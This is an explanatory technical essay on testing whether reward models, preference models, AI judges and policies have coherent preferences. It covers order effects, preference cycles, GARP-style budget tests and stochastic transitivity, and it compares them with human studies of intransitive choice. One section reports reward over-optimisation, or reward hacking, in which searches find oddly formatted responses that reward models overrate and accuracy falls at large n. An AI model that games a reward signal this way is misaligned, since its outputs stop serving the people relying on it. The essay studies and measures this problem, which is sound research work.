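A pairwise preference model reads both responses in one input and computes a separate number for each ordered pair. Three responses make six ordered pairs, and the usual architecture doesn't force the six outputs to be consistent. The model can give A a 70% chance of being preferred to B, B a 70% chance of being preferred to C, and C a 70% chance of being preferred to A. It can also favour whichever of A and B comes first.

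*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes such order effects to language models processing the second response in the context of the first, but not the reverse. Developers reduce these effects by shuffling the order during training, but the outputs remain highly asymmetric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed the accuracy of RRM-7B, a model trained to compare responses, by 46.2 percentage points on one benchmark.

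AI judges have the same weakness. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, gave 534 pairs of responses to four small judges, once in each order. Swapping the order changed which response the judge preferred in 32% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. On a subset of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed between 19 and 47, so random variation doesn't explain the result. Order can affect stronger models too. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 identified the correct one of two mathematical proofs 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second.

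Order effects can create cycles on their own. A judge that always picks the first response will produce one if the tester presents A before B, B before C, and C before A. To prevent this, the tester can run both orders and combine them. If U(A, B) is the model's log-odds for A when A comes first, the combined score is

s(A, B) = ½ (U(A, B) − U(B, A)).

Swapping A and B now only reverses the sign of s. This property, called skew-symmetry, removes order effects but still allows cycles.

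Another remedy is to have the judge score each response separately, which makes it a scalar scorer. The order of the responses then can't affect the scores, but other layout details may. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a cosmetic ordering choice changed rubric-based judges' top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### A score that can represent a cycle

The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, has skew-symmetry built in. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, A gets (a₁, a₂), B gets (b₁, b₂), and

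s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, with P(A over B) = σ(s(A, B)).

The model rescales each pair of numbers so that it marks a point on a circle of radius 1. The score s(A, B) is then the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so A beats every response in the half-circle that follows it. Place three responses at equal distances:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each response is a third of a turn ahead of the next, so s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) are all 0.866. The model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 70% probability. The GPM also multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 0.8 changes the 70% to two-thirds, the rate in the example that no scalar reward could match.

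Without the rescaling, the GPM includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. If A is given the pair (r(A), 1) and B is given (r(B), 1), the score is r(A) − r(B). Larger versions use several circles and add up their scores. With enough circles, the model can represent any skew-symmetric pattern over a finite list of responses. It processes each response only once, whereas an ordinary pairwise model must process every pair.

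Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a limit to this design. On a single circle, a fourth response, D, cannot beat all three members of a cycle, because A, B and C would all have to lie in the half-circle after D. Within a half-circle, each response beats those further along, so A, B and C would form a ranking instead of a cycle. With several circles, D can beat all three in some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of circles, there is a cycle for which no response can beat every member. Their own model therefore adds an ordinary reward difference, r(A) − r(B), to the GPM score.

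Finding no cycles in a trained GPM's verdicts is informative because its architecture allows them, whereas a scalar model's rules them out. A single triple without a cycle is still weak evidence, since verdicts decided by coin flips would form a cycle only a quarter of the time.

For menus of three or more options, GARP and SARP need one choice from the whole menu, which a pairwise model doesn't directly give. If the model's preferences form a cycle, no option beats all the others. The tester has to add a rule for choosing, such as picking the option with the highest average score against the rest, and any violation may come from that rule rather than from the model.

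### Two ways to read a policy's preferences

A policy gives every possible response to a prompt a likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive word fragments. This is one number per response, so the proof for scalar reward models applies and a ranking by likelihood cannot contain a cycle. Longer responses tend to have lower likelihoods because each extra fragment multiplies the likelihood by a number that is at most 1. Some testers may want to correct for length, but the corrected value is still one number per response, so ranking by it cannot produce a cycle either.

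DPO's implicit reward can't cycle either, but it may rank responses differently from likelihood. In the earlier example with β = 1, likelihood ranks B first and the implicit reward ranks A first. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this conflict in general.

The other way is to put both responses in a new prompt and ask the policy "A or B?". The tester reads the answer or compares the probabilities of the two letters. Each pair makes a different prompt with its own distribution over answers, and nothing in the architecture forces these distributions to be consistent with each other. The policy is acting as an AI judge, so its preferences can form cycles or change with the order of the responses. The budget test of GPT-3.5 Turbo also inferred choices from the model's answers to prompts, so the model could have failed it.

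A policy can have a likelihood ranking with no cycles and still give cyclic answers when asked to compare the same responses. DPO adjusts the likelihoods of whole responses to the prompts in its training data, so it affects answers to "A or B?" only indirectly, unless the training data include such questions.

The table below assumes one fixed prompt, no ties and exact search wherever the tester reads choices from scores or likelihoods.

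| Object | How the tester reads a choice | What holds by construction | What is open to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Highest score on the menu | Transitivity, SARP, GARP | Stability when the wording or prompt changes |
| Ordinary pairwise preference model | Response with a probability above one half | None of these axioms | Order effects, transitivity; SARP and GARP with an added rule |
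| General Preference Model | Response with a positive score against the other | No order effects | Transitivity; SARP and GARP with an added rule |
| AI judge comparing two responses | Stated verdict | None of these axioms | Order effects, transitivity; SARP and GARP with an added rule |
| Policy, by likelihood | Most likely response on the menu | Transitivity, SARP, GARP | Stability when the wording or prompt changes |
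| Policy, by its answers | Option it names when asked | None of these axioms | Order effects, transitivity, SARP, GARP |

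## Testing a reward model through the responses that maximise it

A scalar reward model's choices automatically pass GARP if no scores tie and the search is exact. The test is therefore informative only when the search may miss the best response, or when rewording the prompt or response can change the score even though the content stays the same.

### Turning scores into choices

To get a choice from a reward model, the tester fixes a prompt, decides which responses to allow, and searches them for the one with the highest score. This response is called an optimised choice.

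If there are only a few possible responses, the tester can score all of them with the reward model. Nobody can score every possible paragraph, so a common alternative is best-of-n sampling. A language model generates n responses to the prompt, and the tester keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

The tester can also train a policy on the reward and examine its responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. Training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The paper uses preference reward models for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. Training a policy is the least exact of the three methods for finding the maximum, partly because the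 KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

### An exhaustive search of ten reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench public leaderboard. The first prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 of them, and models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

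The researchers used single-token responses because searching every longer response would be impractical. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are about 16 billion two-token responses. Asking for one word makes a single token a sensible reply.

The models' rankings differed a lot. A small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

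To compare the models with people, the researchers took about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors say which of two things they rank higher. The average Kendall correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, they had about 78% of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between a model's ranking and that of the website's users was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another.

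These disagreements show that a tester can't treat one reward model's choices as typical of the others. They don't violate any axiom, because each of the ten models has its own ranking.

### What rewording did to the ranking

Christian and colleagues then replaced "greatest" with "best", and each model's scores for the two prompts were highly correlated. When they asked for the "worst" thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher, as they should. But many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the new ranking wasn't a simple reversal of the old one.

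The researchers describe their findings as "internal inconsistencies within and across reward models". That description is too strong if it means a failure to maximise one objective. A person with perfectly stable preferences would also give a fragment of code a low score as an answer to both the "best" and the "worst" question, because these are different questions and the fragment answers both badly.

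Changing "greatest" to "best" is a better test because the two questions mean almost the same thing. If the tester treats them as one question, every pair of tokens that changes order contradicts a single fixed ranking. The study reports high correlations for this change but doesn't count the reversals, and there could be many even when the correlation is high. With a Kendall correlation of 0.9, for example, 5% of pairs would have changed order.

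Rewording a response can also reverse a preference. The scores that the researchers published for the small Llama-based model include these four:

| Spelling | Love | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised | 2.672 | 2.641 |
| Lower case | 2.281 | 2.406 |

The model ranks "Love" above "Opportunity" but "opportunity" above "love". As with paraphrases, this is a contradiction only if the tester records the capitalised and lowercase spellings of each word as the same option. The contradiction is also weak, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the first gap corresponds to a 51% chance of preferring love and the second to a 53% chance of preferring opportunity.

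Some scores tie exactly. The small Gemma-based model scores both "bliss" and "JOY" at 3.922. Its published scores above 4 are all multiples of 1/32, up to rounding, which suggests that the software stored them in a 16-bit number format. If so, most of its 256,000 tokens probably share a few hundred values. A reward model can therefore produce many ties even though it outputs decimals, at least when it scores a very large set of responses.

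The study's most worrying findings are biases that a coherence test would miss, because a biased ranking can be perfectly consistent. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and the item "Black people" came about 200th in the website's ranking but about 6,600th in the models' average ranking.

### When the search misses the best response

Best-of-n sampling compares only the n responses that the language model produces. Suppose the response that the reward model scores highest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each draw. With n = 512, there is a 60% chance that the sample doesn't include it. If the tester samples twice, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of the samples includes it, so the reward model selects different responses in the two runs. Someone who assumes that both runs compared the same responses will wrongly conclude that the reward model's preference reversed,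 although its scores never changed.

Recording all n responses as the menu removes the apparent violation, because the reward model's choice is then exact for each recorded menu. But the model then can't fail the test, leaving ties aside. A larger n also helps. With n = 8,192, the sample misses the favourite only 0.03% of the time, although it would still almost always miss a response with a one in a million chance of being drawn each time.

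For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. It never adds or removes tokens, so the starting string fixes the length of the result. It also tests only some of the possible swaps, so it may not find the highest-scoring string of that length. Different starting strings can produce different high-scoring strings for the same reward model.

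### When the search finds responses that the model overrates

A stronger search can find responses that the reward model scores very highly but few people would choose. For the small Gemma-based model, the best single token for the "greatest" prompt scored about 4.6, while the token-swapping search found that "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. For a longer answer to "What is the best thing ever?", the search's highest-scoring result ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

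Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they searched harder for responses that the trained models scored highly, the gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point.

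Recent work finds the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct:

| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
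| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues reduced the fall by lowering the scores of unusual responses. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K questions, then subtracted a penalty that grew with the network's prediction error. Accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Using the penalty alone gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so including the reward model's scores lowered accuracy on that test.

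Imperfect scores alone don't explain the rise and fall in true quality, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution. On average, half of the winner's advantage in score then reflects higher true quality, so true quality keeps rising with n, only more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must be especially large among the responses that score highest. The success of the penalty on unusual responses fits this explanation.

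Reward models improve slowly with more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model. They then searched up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached at any search size. The improvement over an average response grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

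### Telling a wrong reward from an incoherent one

Over-optimisation shows that the reward model and the judge of quality rank responses differently, but not that either ranking contains a cycle. In the experiments with a gold model, both rankings come from scalar scores, so neither can contain a cycle.

A tester can check this by adding responses to a menu without removing any. The reward model's score for the winner can then only rise or stay the same. If the winner's gold score falls, the reward model is scoring responses consistently but by the wrong standard. If the reward model's own score for the winner falls, the search has missed a response it had already found, or the scores have changed.

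Over-optimisation can still look like incoherence when the tester describes responses by only a few features. Suppose the tester records only how many examples and caveats each response contains. In one sample, the reward model scores a response with three examples higher than one with three caveats because the response with examples has bold text. In the next sample, the response with three caveats has the bold text and scores higher. The reward model has consistently preferred bold text, but in the tester's record it appears to reverse its preference between examples and caveats.

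### An illustration: a token budget

There is no known GARP test run directly on a reward model. Andrews (August 2026) cites GARP studies of language models and of one forecasting model, but none of a reward model. The design below is an illustration, not a published experiment.

The prompt asks for an explanation of compound interest. The two goods are the number of examples and the number of caveats in the response. Prices are tokens per example and per caveat, and income is a limit of 120 tokens. On the first occasion an example costs 40 tokens and a caveat 20, and on the second these prices are swapped. Three of the possible responses are:

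| Response | Cost on occasion 1 | Cost on occasion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 examples, no caveats | 120 | 60 |
| 2 examples, 2 caveats | 120 | 120 |
| No examples, 3 caveats | 60 | 120 |

A model that picks three examples on the first occasion and three caveats on the second violates GARP, because each time it uses all 120 tokens on one response when the other would have taken 60.

Now suppose the tester writes one fixed text for each combination of examples and caveats. Because the reward model receives the same prompt and the same texts on both occasions, its scores stay the same, and the prices only determine which texts are available. With exact search and no ties, the earlier proof then guarantees a pass, so the tester learns nothing about the model's preferences.

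The result becomes informative if the tester changes one of three things.

The first is the text. If the prices are real lengths, a 20-token example and a 40-token example are different texts with different scores, so the model can fail the test. But the shorter example may also be worse. A shopper who buys fewer apples when they are cheap is not inconsistent if the cheap apples are smaller. It is better to use the prices only in the calculations and write new paraphrases of equal length for each menu. A failure then shows that the model's ranking of examples and caveats depends on the wording.

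The second is the prompt. The tester can keep the texts fixed and state the prices and the limit in the question. This tests whether the stated prices change how the model values examples and caveats. Some change may be sensible, since a request for a very short answer could be a reason to drop caveats.

The third is what chooses the response. A policy trained on the reward can write the response itself, and the tester counts the examples and caveats in it. This tests the policy instead of the reward model, and the policy may fail only because it miscounts tokens.

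### Controls for such a test

Before attributing a violation to the reward model's preferences, the tester needs to know how much scores vary between paraphrases. They can write perhaps ten versions of each text, run the test once on each text's average score, and then run it many times with one randomly chosen version of each. If violations appear only in the random runs, wording is the likely cause. Andrews says that violations caused by paraphrasing "count". That makes sense for a penalty meant to discourage unstable behaviour, but a tester who wants to explain a failure still has to separate the effect of wording from that of the model's preferences.

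Formatting should stay the same across versions. In one of the benchmark's mathematics tests, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of some reward models fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

If paraphrasing a text typically moves its score by 0.2, a gap of 0.03 between two texts is very weak evidence of a preference. The tester can set a threshold in advance, ignore comparisons with smaller gaps, and report how the result changes with the threshold. Exact ties need a rule that doesn't depend on the order of the menu, such as treating every top-scoring text as chosen.

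Length is a problem here because it is also the price. If a reward model prefers longer responses and the tester uses real lengths as prices, every response that uses all 120 tokens gets the same score, and a tie-breaking rule decides how many examples and caveats the winner has. The choices could then violate GARP even though "longer is better" is a coherent objective. Giving all the texts the same length avoids this. Testers can't assume that developers removed length effects in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods and found that a correction for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

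The tester also needs to know how often random choices would pass. On each of the two occasions above, four combinations use exactly 120 tokens. A chooser that picks one of the four at random each time violates GARP in only 3 of the 16 possible pairs of choices, so it passes 81% of the time. A useful test would need many more budgets.

An untrained reward model with random weights is a second benchmark. It can fail a test that uses paraphrases, but it may still pass more often than random choice because similar texts tend to get similar scores even before training. A trained model's pass rate has to be higher than the untrained model's before it is much evidence of what the trained model learned from the comparisons.

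## Testing choices that vary from one sample to the next

GARP and the other axioms covered so far treat each choice as fixed. But language models sample their answers, so an AI judge that compares responses A and B ten times with the same prompt may prefer A only seven times. The tester therefore has to work with P(A over B), the probability that the judge prefers A to B, and needs conditions that these probabilities must meet if they come from coherent preferences.

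A policy asked "A or B?" may answer differently from one sample to the next, so the tester needs to ask repeatedly to estimate the probability of each choice. A pairwise preference model outputs this probability directly, so the tester can check the conditions below without sampling. A scalar reward model's scores don't vary, and probabilities computed from them with the Bradley–Terry formula automatically satisfy every condition.

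### How much one cycle proves

Suppose a judge has no preferences and tosses a coin to choose within each pair of three options, A, B and C. There are eight equally likely sets of verdicts. Six match a ranking, and the other two are the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" and its reverse, so the judge produces a cycle 25% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues, 2013) used this benchmark for fish. It counted females as choosing transitively only if transitive orderings of three males occurred more than 75% of the time.

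A judge with a genuine ranking also produces cycles sometimes. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with scores one point apart and probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%, judging each pair once gives a cycle about 13% of the time. A single cycle could therefore come from this judge, from the coin tosser, or from a judge whose preferences are cyclic.

Counting cycles among many options doesn't solve the problem. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine 102 options numbered from 0 to 101 and a chooser who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, one for each number in between. In both cases, reversing a single choice would restore the ranking.

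Repeating each question and taking the majority verdict helps only if the judge has a preference. If every verdict is a coin toss, the majority of 21 verdicts is also a coin toss. When three options are compared in pairs, the three majority verdicts then still form a cycle 25% of the time.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity extends transitivity to probabilities. Take any three options, labelled so that P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½. The three standard versions are:

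- **Weak:** P(A over C) ≥ ½.
- **Moderate:** P(A over C) ≥ the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C).
- **Strong:** P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

If P(A over B) is 0.6 and P(B over C) is 0.8, then P(A over C) must be at least 0.5 under weak stochastic transitivity, 0.6 under moderate and 0.8 under strong. The weak version holds for every three options exactly when the majority choices are transitive.

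The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong version. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) are both at least zero. Their sum, r(A) − r(C), is therefore at least as large as either. A larger gap in scores never gives a lower probability, so P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C).

The argument doesn't depend on the logistic function. Suppose the judge adds random noise to both scores in each comparison and picks the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, the difference between two of them has the same distribution for every pair. The probability that A wins is then some increasing function of r(A) − r(B), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

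The strong version depends on the noise being equally large for every option. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 1.1, 1 and 0, and the noise is normal with standard deviations of 2, 0 and 1, so A is hard for the judge to assess and B is easy. The judge prefers A to B 52% of the time, B to C 84%, and A to C 69%. The strong version fails because A beats C less often than B does, even though the average scores give a clear ranking and the majority verdicts agree with it.

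Probabilities can also satisfy the strong version without being explained by scores alone. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preference strengths into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. If A, B and C have scores one point apart on the log-odds scale, adding a cycle of strength 0.4 raises the log-odds of A over B and of B over C from 1 to 1.4, and lowers those of A over C from 2 to 1.6. The probabilities are then 80%, 80% and 83%. These satisfy the strong version, but given the first two, the Bradley–Terry model requires the third to be 94%. In this example the strong version fails only when the cycle's strength exceeds 0.5, and the weak version only when it exceeds 2.

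### A cycle made from three coherent rankings

Suppose that the earlier judge of accuracy, brevity and tone no longer counts wins, but picks one criterion at random for each comparison and follows it. Accuracy ranks the responses ABC, brevity BCA and tone CAB. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so

P(A over B) = P(B over C) = P(C over A) = 2/3.

These probabilities violate even the weak version, yet the judge follows a coherent ranking every time. The same probabilities arise if three labellers each hold one of the rankings and a randomly chosen labeller answers each question. These probabilities form the two-thirds cycle that no scalar reward could match.

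Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to her. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her choices between pairs of places form this cycle. Her goal is always to walk less, but her ranking of places depends on where she starts.

This is a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If ties never occur, each draw ranks the options, so for choices from a finite list the model is a mixture of rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, state that all random utility models satisfy the strong version, but they use the term only for models that add independent and identically distributed noise to fixed scores. Random utility models in the wider sense used here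 can violate even the weak version.

Mixtures of rankings do have limits. Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two, because agreeing with all three or none would make it a cycle. The average over a mixture must lie in the same range:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The three-ranking example, with each probability at two-thirds, reaches the upper limit exactly, so a random utility model can produce it. If each probability is 0.7 instead, as in the General Preference Model's cycle, the sum is 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce that sum, so no random utility model can produce the cycle.

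Replacing P(C over A) with 1 − P(A over C) turns the upper limit into the *triangle inequality*:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A second adviser in the same story picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. No mixture of rankings fits these choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. A mixture with the first two probabilities would have to put A above C at least 80% of the time. Yet the choices pass the weak version, and most people would find this adviser the more rational of the two.

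The examples so far compare as follows:

| Example | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one point apart | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unequal noise | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.69 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Three rankings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
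| 70% cycle | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

With three options, the moderate version guarantees that some mixture fits. If P(A over C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, the left-hand side of the triangle inequality is at most the larger of those two, which can't exceed 1. The weak version doesn't guarantee that a mixture fits.

### More options and larger menus

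For up to five options, pairwise probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when every triple of options satisfies the triangle inequalities. Five options give 20 inequalities to check. With six or more options, further inequalities apply, and searching directly for a mixture is easier.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) do this for seven options. They write each of the 5,040 possible rankings as a list of 21 zeros and ones, one for each pair of options. The weighted averages of these lists form a shape called the *linear ordering polytope*, and a linear program checks whether the observed probabilities lie inside it. The number of rankings reaches 3.6 million for ten options, so this simple version of the method suits small sets of options.

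Choices from larger menus allow a stricter test. Write P(x, M) for the probability of choosing x from menu M. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that a random utility model requires, for every menu M and every option x in it,

Σ (−1)^k × P(x, N) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every menu N that contains all of M, and k is the number of options in N that are not in M. Under a random utility model, the sum is the probability that x ranks above everything else in M and below everything outside it. A probability can't be negative.

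With three options and M = {A, B}, the condition for A is

P(A, {A, B}) − P(A, {A, B, C}) ≥ 0.

So adding C can't make A more popular. If a judge picks A over B half the time but picks A 60% of the time once C joins the menu, no mixture of rankings explains it. With M = {A}, the condition becomes

1 − P(A, {A, B}) − P(A, {A, C}) + P(A, {A, B, C}) ≥ 0.

In the three-ranking example, this is 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/3, which is the share of BCA, the only ranking that puts A last.

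Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that these conditions are also sufficient, provided the tester knows the choice probabilities for every menu. With only five options, there are already 26 menus of two or more. A tester who has only pairwise data can't check the conditions and has to use the polytope instead.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A more demanding condition is that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to menus of more than two options, in which the probability of choosing x is proportional to e^(r(x)). The odds of A against B are then e^(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is on the menu.

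Random utility models allow the odds between two responses to change when a third is added. In the three-ranking example, A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 when they are the only options. When C is also available, each response comes first in one ranking, so the odds of choosing A over B fall to 1 to 1.

A judge can even have a sensible reason to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose it picks A or B equally often, depending on which criterion it applies. If the tester adds a paraphrase of A, the judge should still pick B half the time and split the other half between the two versions of A. The odds of the original A against B then fall from 1:1 to 1:2. If the two versions of A are equally attractive, independence would instead require each of the three options to win a third of the time.

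Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that language models choose their next token exactly as this extended formula describes. The model computes a score for each token, and sampling is equivalent to adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picking the token with the highest total. For a fixed prompt, the odds between two tokens therefore don't depend on which other tokens are allowed. But adding a third option to the question changes the prompt, and therefore the scores. In their experiments, adding an asset that was plainly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other.

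### The dispute over Tversky's experiment

Psychologists have argued over these conditions since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported that people's choices between gambles could be intransitive. Across his five gambles, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Tversky expected people choosing between neighbouring gambles to ignore the small difference in chances and take the larger prize. He expected them to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart, which would complete a cycle.

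Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitivity. Each chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between to stop them remembering their answers. Tversky treated the majority choice as the preference, tested weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that it failed.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's statistical test was wrong, because the usual significance thresholds don't apply to a hypothesis that is a set of inequalities. With the correct threshold, only one participant's violation was significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't consider mixtures of rankings.

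Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people's choice proportions could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Six of Tversky's eight participants had proportions that no such mixture could produce exactly, but only one differed by more than sampling error would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of choices. In 23 of these, the proportions satisfied every triangle inequality, a condition that any such mixture must meet. Two sets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly, which is about as many as one would expect by chance at the 5% level.

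Their data also show that counting cycles is misleading. The student's two sets of choices with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples. Twelve sets with no significant violation contained more than 29, and six of those twelve fitted a mixture perfectly.

The authors conclude that there is little evidence for intransitive preferences in people, and that much of what others had reported as intransitivity was variation in people's choices. To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated 1,000 choosers with random probabilities that no mixture could produce, and the test detected 77% of them. Mild cycles are much harder to detect. If each option in a cycle is chosen over the next 70% of the time, the sum exceeds the limit by only 0.1, while its standard error with 20 answers per pair is about 0.18. Strong cycles are therefore unlikely in these choices, but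 the study can't rule out weak ones.

Some psychologists still defend Tversky's finding. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. Such violations don't prove that a person's preferences are intransitive, because a mixture of transitive rankings can also produce them.

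Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for intransitivity is thin but objects that intransitive choices can pass the new test. For example, someone might answer all three questions in each of 100 rounds, giving the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. Every round is intransitive, but each probability in the first cycle is 0.66, so the sum is 1.98 and the choices pass. A pass shows that some mixture of rankings could have produced the proportions, but a mixture of cycles may fit them equally well.

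Birnbaum's remedy is to ask each question twice in every round and to analyse whole rounds. If people's preferences stay fixed within a round, any disagreement between the two answers is an error. The tester can therefore estimate the error rate from how often the answers disagree. For example, an error rate of 10% makes them disagree 18% of the time. Someone who always ranks ABC and errs 10% of the time gives cyclic answers in 9% of rounds. Many more cycles than that would suggest that the preferences themselves are sometimes cyclic.

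This remedy doesn't carry over directly to language models. If the tester sends every question in a separate call, the answers are independent, and the three pairwise probabilities determine how often each pattern appears, so grouping the answers into rounds adds no information. For grouping to help, the three questions would have to share something that varies between rounds, such as a conversation or a passage of reasoning, but then earlier answers could influence later ones.

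### Running the tests on a language model

Testers can estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times. If each choice in a three-way cycle has a probability of 70%, the probabilities sum to 2.1, which is 0.1 above the limit of 2 (two-thirds each). Testers need about 250 samples per pair for that excess to equal two standard errors. If the model answers with a single token, they can instead read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, as Wasson and colleagues did. This removes sampling error, but it requires software that reveals token probabilities, and it measures only the answer the model would give before any written reasoning.

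Testing each pair in both orders prevents the false cycles described earlier and also exposes false passes. Suppose a judge picks the first response 90% of the time regardless of content. If the tester always lists responses alphabetically, this judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.9, and passes every transitivity test. If the tester reverses the order, the judge gives the opposite ranking and passes again. The tester has to compare the two rankings to see that the judge has no preference among the responses.

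Averaging the orders gives 0.5 for every pair, which also passes. In general, averaging can turn two failures of the mixture test into a pass, but it can't turn two passes into a failure, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. With the weak version of the test, averaging can do both. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one condition and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. Testers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

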